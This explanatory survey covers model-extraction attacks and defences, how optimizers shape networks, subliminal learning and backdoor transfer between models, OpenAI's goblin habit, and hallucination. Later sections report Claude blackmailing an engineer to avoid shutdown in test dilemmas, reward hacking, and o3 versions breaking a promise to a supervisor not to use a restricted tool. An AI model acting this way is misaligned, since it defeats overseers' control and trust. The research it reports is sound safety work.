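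Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, tested rounding as a defence for small ReLU networks, along with an attack adapted to overcome it. Rounding to steps of about 0.0000000005 reduced the 2020 attack from eight successes in nine to none, but the adapted attack succeeded in all six attempts at that setting. The adapted attack failed in five of six attempts when the steps were about 0.00003, which changed the outputs by five parts in a million on average. Rounding this fine may not protect other networks, because in a preliminary test on a network with a second hidden layer, the attack succeeded with steps of 0.008. Some of the successes were poor copies, since a copy counted as a success if its average error was less than half the size of a typical output.

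Hasan and Vassilev saw the same pattern with smooth activation functions. Rounding and random noise both disrupted their attack, but once they changed its step size, it recovered the weight directions almost as well as before. No amount of rounding can fully protect small ReLU networks, because attacks on them can succeed with labels alone.

### Training a network to resist

In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed the first defence built into a network's weights. They added a term to the objective function that makes chosen neurons learn similar weights. These neurons should then switch on or off at nearly the same inputs, so an attacker sees the bends they cause in the network's output mixed together. Existing attacks failed to recover the protected networks within 48 hours.

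*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) overcame this defense. Neurons with similar weights can still switch at different inputs. For example, ReLU(2x − 1) bends at x = 0.5 and ReLU(2.01x − 1) bends at about x = 0.4975, so an attacker can tell them apart by varying x in steps smaller than the gap. The old attack had failed mainly because it grouped measurements from different neurons together. A stricter grouping rule raised recovery of the protected first layer from 0% to 100% on all six networks tested, not counting the signs, which are recovered in a separate step.

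The defence had stopped one program without removing the information it was searching for. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developers tested a defence against attackers who knew about it and adapted. Limiting the number of queries also helps, since most of these attacks need thousands or millions. Such limits are less effective against someone with many accounts, and they don't help once the attacker has a device that runs the model without connecting to the provider.

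## The same network trained with a different optimizer

Kurian and Aysu changed the trained weights by changing the objective. Changing the optimizer or the initial weights can also change the trained weights, even when the architecture, data and objective stay the same.

### Three rules for the same gradient

For a table of weights W with gradient G and step size η, the SGD step from the first section is

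W ← W − η·G

Most developers add momentum, which replaces G with a running total of recent gradients, M ← μ·M + G, where μ is a little below 1.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba published in *Adam* (2014), also takes account of how large each weight's recent gradients were. For every weight w, it keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

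w ← w − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam corrects this at step t by using m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A weight with the same gradient at every step moves by η each time, whether that gradient is 5 or 0.005. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the weight hardly moves. For example, with the usual β₁ of 0.9, if the gradient is 1 and then −1, the second step is about 5% as long as the first.

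Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Muon* (2024), treats the table as a whole. Mathematicians can write any table of numbers as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each direction. Muon leaves out the strengths:

W ← W − η·UVᵀ

A layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a gradient matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). If both inputs are 1, the matrix gives 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, which multiplies the inputs by 3. If the inputs are 1 and −1, it gives 1 and −1, which multiplies them by 1. The gradient therefore acts along two directions, (1, 1) with strength 3 and (1, −1) with strength 1.

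| Optimizer | Rows of the update | Strength for inputs (1, 1) | Strength for inputs (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SGD keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between the strengths of the two directions. *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions* (2023) shows that on Adam's first step, the corrected averages equal the gradient and its square. Adam therefore divides each entry by its own size, and every entry becomes 1. The second direction came from the difference between the 2s and the 1s, so it disappears. Later steps average several gradients and are usually less extreme. Muon pushes equally along both directions, and would do so even if their strengths were 3 and 0.01 and the weaker direction were only noise.

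In *From SGD to Muon* (2026), Massena, Friedrich and Serrurier describe SGD and Muon as the two ends of one family of updates, UΣ^(1/p)Vᵀ. Setting p to 1 gives SGD, and a very large p gives Muon. Setting p to 2 would reduce a 3-to-1 ratio between singular values to about 1.7 to 1. The researchers estimate that the best p differs between layers and can change suddenly during training.

Finding the directions exactly at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a series of matrix multiplications. Muon works only on tables of weights, so developers combine it with another optimizer. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) trained a Portuguese language model using Muon for the attention and feedforward weights and AdamW for the embeddings, biases and normalization.

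Muon's main attraction is speed. *T-MUON* (2026) reports that a language model with 60 million parameters reached a perplexity of 20.58 with Muon and 23.89 with AdamW. At 350 million parameters the gap was smaller, 11.60 against 11.92.

### Strongest feature first, or all together

When one of two networks reaches a lower loss after the same amount of training, the two may also have learned different things. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared the order in which networks trained with SGD and Muon learn the features of their training data. They began with linear networks, which have no activation function and are simple enough to analyse exactly.

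SGD learns the features of such a network one at a time, starting with the strongest. The time it takes to learn a feature is proportional to 1/s, where s is the feature's strength, so a feature a quarter as strong takes four times as long. The network therefore passes through a series of simple solutions before reaching a complicated one, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. A simplified version of Muon learns all the features at the same rate, so it finishes the weak ones first because they have less growing to do. The time it takes to learn a feature is proportional to √s.

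Dragutinović and colleagues then trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, adding to each image one lit pixel whose position depended on the digit. The network could use either the digit's shape or the pixel. To find out which it used, they tested it on images where the pixel was in the position for a different digit. The network trained with SGD relied more on the shape, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel.

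The result depended on the brightness of the pixel. With a faint pixel, SGD did better on ordinary digits that had no extra pixel. With a bright one, Muon did better, because the pixel was the strongest feature and SGD learned it first. These comparisons use the highest score each network reached at any time during training. To know when to stop training, a developer would need test images without the pixel, which someone who had not noticed the pixel would not have.

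A backdoor trigger in poisoned data is also a small mark that predicts a label, so the optimizer may affect how readily a network learns the trigger. This experiment doesn't settle that, because its pixel always predicted the same label as the digit, whereas a trigger usually predicts a different label from the rest of the image.

SGD did better on two tasks with a shared rule to discover. The first had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, which all shared one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with SGD gave the right outputs for the other 35 too, while the one trained with simplified Muon had memorized the 14.

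In the second task, a small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The researchers then tested it on steps of −2, such as 1, 7, 5, 3. It predicted these sequences nearly as well as those with steps of 2 when trained with SGD, but poorly when trained with Muon. The SGD network relied mostly on one attention head, while the Muon network used both heads more equally.

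All these networks are tiny, and the researchers chose the tasks to expose a weakness in Muon. They point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD. The practical choice for a language model is between Adam and Muon, and these two tasks provide no evidence about that choice.

### How many neurons do the work

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) measures what changes when two networks learn the same method in different ways. The networks added numbers mod 31 and had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. Both versions used Adam, with the same training examples and starting weights, and differed only in how they distributed the learning signal in the first hidden layer.

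A neuron's learning signal here is the gradient of its incoming weights. In ordinary training, some neurons get a much larger gradient than others. In the modified version, the researchers rescaled each neuron's gradient to the layer's average length, without changing its direction, before passing it to Adam.

They then calculated how many neurons were effectively in use. If a is the overall size of a neuron's outgoing weights, the effective number is

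(sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

Four neurons of size 1 count as four, but four of sizes 3, 1, 0 and 0 count as 16/10, or 1.6. By this measure, the ordinary network used about 154 of its 256 neurons, and the modified one used about 254. Both ran the cosine algorithm described earlier.

The cause is that weight decay can outweigh a weak gradient. In these networks, weight decay adds 0.001 times each weight to that weight's gradient before Adam rescales the result. Suppose two neurons each have a weight of 1, so the decay term is 0.001. If the first weight's gradient is −0.005, the sum is −0.004 and Adam raises the weight. If the second weight's gradient is −0.0005, the sum is +0.0005 and Adam lowers it. Because Adam divides by the size of the sum, both weights can move by a full step, so a neuron with a weak gradient shrinks quickly.

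Two further tests support this explanation. Adjusting only each neuron's decay term spread the work as widely as rescaling the gradients did. The work stayed concentrated when the gradients were rescaled without changing each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay.

Replacing Adam with Muon or any of six other common optimizers did not spread the computation across more neurons. Muon evens out the directions in a weight matrix, but each direction can involve many neurons, and Muon still mixes the decay term with the gradient. Only the network trained with Nero, which rescales each neuron's gradient separately, used nearly all its neurons.

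| | Ordinary network (154) | Modified network (254) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Average accuracy while deleting up to 80% of neurons at random | 67.4% | 77.0% |
| The same, deleting the largest neurons first | 33.2% | 58.1% |
| Most damaging deletions needed to push accuracy below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable with accuracy above 90%, smallest first | 62% | 20% |
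| Training passes needed to learn subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |
| Training passes needed to learn multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to about nine wrong answers instead of one among the 384 unseen sums. With 2,048 neurons per layer, the two networks were equally accurate, although the ordinary network used about 332 neurons and the modified network used 2,046.

The modified network tolerates deletions better because no single neuron matters very much. The ordinary network is easier to prune (shrink by removing neurons) because about 84 of its neurons do almost nothing. Those neurons also help it learn subtraction, which combines the same waves in a different way. When the researchers removed them before training the network on subtraction, it needed 1,204 passes instead of 652. The modified network learned subtraction no faster than a new network, which needs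 1,410 passes. Neither network had an advantage in multiplication, which a new network learns in 1,200 passes.

An assessor who knows a network's accuracy and the method it learned still doesn't know how it responds to damage. However, the test covers only deleted neurons. A flipped exponent bit can make a weight huge instead of removing it, and spreading the computation across more neurons may not protect against that. The idle neurons also resemble the spare capacity that the NCSC warns about, since further training can put them to use, but Sager and colleagues did not try to hide anything in them.

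The effect depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay. AdamW, which most language-model developers use instead of Adam, applies the decay separately rather than adding it to the gradient. In a 30-million-parameter language model, 24% of the feedforward neurons were almost unused after training with Adam and decay added to the gradient, compared with 0.9% after training with AdamW.

### Does the optimizer shape solutions in general?

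Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed. A neural network's loss has many low points, and optimizers that take different paths can reach different ones. Only speed would matter if the loss were shaped like a single bowl, because every working optimizer would reach the same lowest point. The optimizer therefore helps determine which functions a network can reach among those its architecture can represent.

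To illustrate this with forgetting, they trained a network to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, without showing it the earlier digits again. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how weights affect each other, it kept some ability to distinguish earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's step size did not eliminate this difference.

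Another example is an optimizer designed to produce networks that are easy to prune. It multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's size. If the power is 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and the developer can remove them after training. Scaling the updates this way slows training, which the developer accepts to get a smaller network.

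Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network's formula can often achieve the same thing. They respond that a developer who adapts an existing model usually cannot change its architecture but can still choose the optimizer.

Results on other tasks support the claim that solutions differ, but they don't show that one optimizer's solutions are generally better. Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, tuned Adam and Muon separately and trained each network from four random starts. Networks trained with Muon were 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points more accurate at recognising 3D shapes across all three architectures. They also had lower average error on nine of 12 properties of small molecules, though many of those differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The two optimizers did about equally well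 on a peptide dataset, and Adam did better on ZINC, another set of molecules.

The learned weights differed too. On the 3D shapes, Muon's networks spread their weights and activations over more independent directions than Adam's. This spread accompanied higher accuracy, although a similar spread in the task with 49 combinations accompanied memorization and poor results on new cases. In the forgetting experiments, Shampoo, a close relative of Muon, produced activations that occupied fewer directions than Adam's. An assessor therefore can't infer a network's strengths from the name of its optimizer.

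### A trait that passes through unrelated outputs

The starting weights can matter even more than the optimizer. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs picks up a trait that those outputs don't mention. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated one such experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They gave a copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the fresh copy chose the cat in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a copy trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

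Another experiment from Cloud and colleagues, using handwritten digits, shows the role of the starting weights more clearly. The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and learns to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, with no digits or labels in its training data.

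The student nevertheless learns to recognise digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran the experiment 100 times. The student's accuracy averaged 55% and ranged from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Li and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer to test which conditions the effect needs.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
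|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| Same start, only the meaningless outputs' weights can change | 8.4% |
| Same start, only the hidden layer can change | 73.1% |
| No training | 8.4% |

A network with three weights shows how this works. Its hidden value is h = w·x, its useful output is a·h, and its meaningless output is b·h. Only w can change, and it starts at 1, while a is fixed at 1 and b at 2. For an input of 1, the teacher should produce a useful output of 2 but produces 1. One training step raises w to 1.5, which raises the useful output to 1.5 and the meaningless output from 2 to 3.

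The student starts with the same weights and learns to produce a meaningless output of 3. To do so, it has to raise w to 1.5, which also brings its useful output closer to 2. If the student had started with b = −2 instead, it would have to change w to −1.5 to produce 3, and its useful output would fall from 1 to −1.5, further from the target.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let Δ be the change that one small training step made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of rates at which the outputs change with each weight. With a shared start, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size ε that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ε·Jᵀ(JΔ). To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ:

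Δ·(ε·JᵀJΔ) = ε·|JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. The teacher's step went against the gradient of the teacher's own loss, so the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. If the starting weights differ, the two Js differ, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. In Kitkana and Arora's runs, each of about 300 steps, the student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. But when they removed the component in that direction from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before.

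This would be a good defence if the developer knew which trait to remove. Liminal training doesn't require this knowledge. It keeps the student close to its original outputs early in training, then gradually relaxes the restriction, but it only reduced accuracy from 55% to 49%.

### Transfer between different models

In language models, a shared start usually strengthens the effect but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained versions of a small model, Pythia-160M, on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any student with an unbiased teacher. The last column gives the median increase in probability among those students.

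| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference also passed between models of different sizes and architectures. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so they may overstate the practical risk. In the OLMo family, the starting weights seemed to matter less. The median increase was 2.1 points for models with the same starting weights and different training text, and 3.4 points for models with different starting weights and the same training text.

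Some of the signal is simple enough for a different model to learn. Tang and colleagues made new lists of random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. Other parts of the signal depend on details that only related models share. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's starting weights made the transfer stronger.

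*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for language models, in which the student learns to imitate the effect of a steering vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model towards a trait when added to its activations. In this account, part of the effect works only in the model the vector came from. The researchers also found that traits they could not produce by adding a vector failed to transfer.

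*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes the effect to LoRA, the training method that Subramanian and colleagues tried on OLMo-1B. Tang and colleagues found transfer without LoRA when they trained every weight with plain SGD. Their result also counts against an earlier suggestion that the effect needs an optimizer like Adam, though SGD required a much larger step size.

Many developers now train a student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that starting the student and teacher from the same initial weights gave no consistent advantage in this kind of training. The probabilities can carry a preference more directly than the text, because they include a probability for the animal's name even when the text doesn't mention it. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost none of the preference passed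 from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model, but some still passed between copies of the same model.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors can pass between models, just as favourite animals can. A Qwen model became much better at counting letters after training on general answers from a copy that had learned to count them. But a Nemotron model trained on answers from a Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, which scored 9.3%.

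Searching training data for unwanted content is therefore not enough when another model wrote the data. An assessor should also ask which model wrote it, whether anyone tested that model for backdoors, and whether it shares an ancestor with the model being assessed. The assessor should check the answers, because published models are not always trained as described. Tang and colleagues found that a published set of Pythia models, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had all started from the same ones, so they had to train new models for their comparison.

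## How a reward for playful style made OpenAI's models mention goblins

From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and OpenAI traced much of the increase to one of the rewards used in training. The habit seems to have spread more openly than in subliminal learning, where a preference passes between models through text that never mentions it. The explanation starts with the objective function, because a language model trains on several objectives in turn.

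### From predicting text to earning rewards

In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. The loss for one token is its cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The perplexity used in the section on super weights is the exponential of the average loss over a text.

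The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each token's logit. It equals the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next. In the earlier example, "open", "unlocked" and "broken" had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the text continues with "unlocked", the rates are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09, so a training step raises the logit of "unlocked" and lowers the other two. The step is the same whether or not the door was unlocked. If 70% of similar texts continue with "open" and 30% with "unlocked", the average loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

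Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a much smaller set of example conversations, which developers select to show how an assistant should answer. People write some of the examples and models write others. Every token in a selected answer counts as correct, including an odd word that nobody meant to teach.

Reinforcement learning has no correct next token. The model writes whole answers, called rollouts, and a grader gives each one a score, the reward. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, or another network that scores the writing. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. In the simplest version, the logit of each answer changes by

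step size × probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a model gives a plain answer with probability 0.9 and an answer with a goblin metaphor with probability 0.1. The grader scores the plain answer 0.7 and the goblin answer 0.8, so the average reward is 0.71. With a step size of 1, the goblin answer's logit rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.71) = 0.009, and the plain answer's falls by the same amount. These small changes add up because the grader scores the goblin answer higher at every step. After about 67 steps the model gives the goblin answer half the time, and after about 133 steps, 90% of the time. Training can only reward answers the model actually writes, so this process amplifies habits that already appear in some rollouts.

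### Where OpenAI found the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and it has not published the starting rates.

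GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase and a clue to its cause. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions to the model's prompt. The "Nerdy" personality called for a playful and wise mentor who acknowledges the strangeness of the world and uses playful language to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

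Those instructions could explain some of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training had added to it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

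Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions became more common in answers with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The frequencies could still differ, since a rise from 3 to 9 mentions per 100 answers and a rise from 3 to 9 per 10,000 are both threefold.

This pattern could arise because the model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy prompt. A training step for one case can therefore change the output for the other, just as training the door network on (1,1) changed its output for (1,0). For example, if training adds 1.1 to the logit of "goblin" regardless of the prompt, the word becomes about three times as likely wherever it was rare before. OpenAI has not reported whether anything like this happened inside the model.

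### How the habit outlasted the reward

Developers often reuse rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. Some of these answers then become fine-tuning examples. Cross-entropy treats each token in an example as the correct next token, so fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to write "goblin". Removing the reward at that point does not remove the habit, because the examples still mention goblins.

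OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

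As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, which another product may run with a different prompt. When a product relies on an instruction like this, an assessor should therefore also test the model without it.

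### Testing the explanation

All of this evidence comes from comparing outputs. The most direct test would be to train the same model twice and change only the Nerdy reward, but OpenAI does not report doing this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that their standard process at Anthropic includes this kind of test. When they suspect that a training environment causes a problem, they train with and without it.

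The reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16 of them. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, creature words would score higher in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the preference could still be slight, because the percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

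The reward may also have favoured playfulness in general. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and those could have earned the higher score. An easy test would be to replace "goblin" with an ordinary noun, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again. Mentions of goblins would spread in either case, but the result matters for choosing a remedy, because if the reward favours playfulness, another word may take the place of one that is filtered out.

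The scores, the concentration in one personality and the rise during training are all evidence that the Nerdy reward was a cause, but how much of the increase it caused is unknown. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and its account does not explain why the models first mentioned goblins. It is also hard to tell how much each fix helped, because the company removed the reward and filtered the data together.

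### Why safety training often spreads less

The models mentioned goblins even under prompts where nobody had rewarded them for it. In safety training, by contrast, good behaviour often fails to appear outside the situations used in training. Kutasov and colleagues studied this problem with fictional dilemmas in which Claude, acting as an agent, could do something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. The researchers think the lack of training on tasks with tools largely caused the blackmail.

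They tried several kinds of supervised fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

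The last two rows have the same score, but training on advice worked better outside this test. Training on dilemmas like the test's did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result in an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. A good test score can therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere if the developer trained it on similar cases.

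The quality of the advice mattered as much as the topic. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Training on documents can also help. In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models adopted different values from identical alignment fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had trained on first.

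Lindsey still reported in December 2026 that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the researchers chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, and a problem nobody has learned to measure may be harder to fix.

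The contrast with the goblins comes partly from judging the two results by different standards. If a rare word becomes three times as common under other prompts, people say the habit has spread, even if most answers never contain it. If safety training cuts blackmail by a third in the setting it covers, people are disappointed. The tasks also differ, because a small increase in one logit can make a word more common everywhere, while a model that avoids blackmail has to recognise many situations in which blackmail is possible. The habit of mentioning goblins may also have spread over several rounds of fine-tuning. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has compared the two kinds of training in one experiment.

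### When the scoring rule rewards guessing

OpenAI rewarded goblins by accident, but an objective can also cause trouble when it measures exactly what its designers chose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

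The problem begins in pretraining. Suppose the training text never gives a person's birthday and nothing else there helps predict it. When completing a sentence about that birthday, the model minimizes its average cross-entropy by giving each of the 365 dates the same probability. A date drawn from those probabilities is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no such errors but would be very bad at predicting text.

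Kalai and colleagues proved a general version by turning the language model into a classifier. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Its test set is half valid statements and half random errors. With V as the number of valid statements, the result is

share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × (share the classifier gets wrong) − V/E − δ

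The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching real frequencies around that threshold, and pretraining tends to keep it small. For an unknowable birthday, the classifier can only guess and gets about half its cases wrong. Twice a half is 1, and V/E is only 1/364, so nearly every date the model produces must be an error. The researchers also use this approach to derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

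Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model does better by not answering.

In general, with a penalty of t/(1 − t), guessing pays only when the model's confidence is above t.

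| Answer only above | Penalty for an error | Average score at 30% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with some false details. They want the main benchmarks to change because a few extra tests for hallucination would have little influence by comparison.

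The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but whether the tests made a particular model hallucinate would depend on how far its developer trained or selected it for high scores on them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another possible cause. Many graders are networks trained on human ratings, and people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Reinforcement learning with such a grader can make a model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

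Researchers have since tried rewarding models for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, including mathematics problems. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward matters because it sets how confident a model should be before answering. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.4, a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 40% sure. If "I don't know" earned 0.9, the model would do better to abstain even when it is 80% sure.

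Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in each question, which requires no retraining. If an assessor asks the same questions with penalties of 1, 3 and 9, a well-calibrated model should withhold more answers as the penalty rises, and the answers it still gives should be right more often.

### Learning the behaviour or seeking the reward

A model that adjusts to a stated penalty is following the question's instructions. A model might also adjust to what it believes a grader rewards, whether or not the developer or user wants that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

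Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A model may learn to skip difficult software tests, for instance, without representing a grader internally. A reward-seeking model may also behave well if it expects a reward for doing so.

To tell the possibilities apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies on invented articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

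The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

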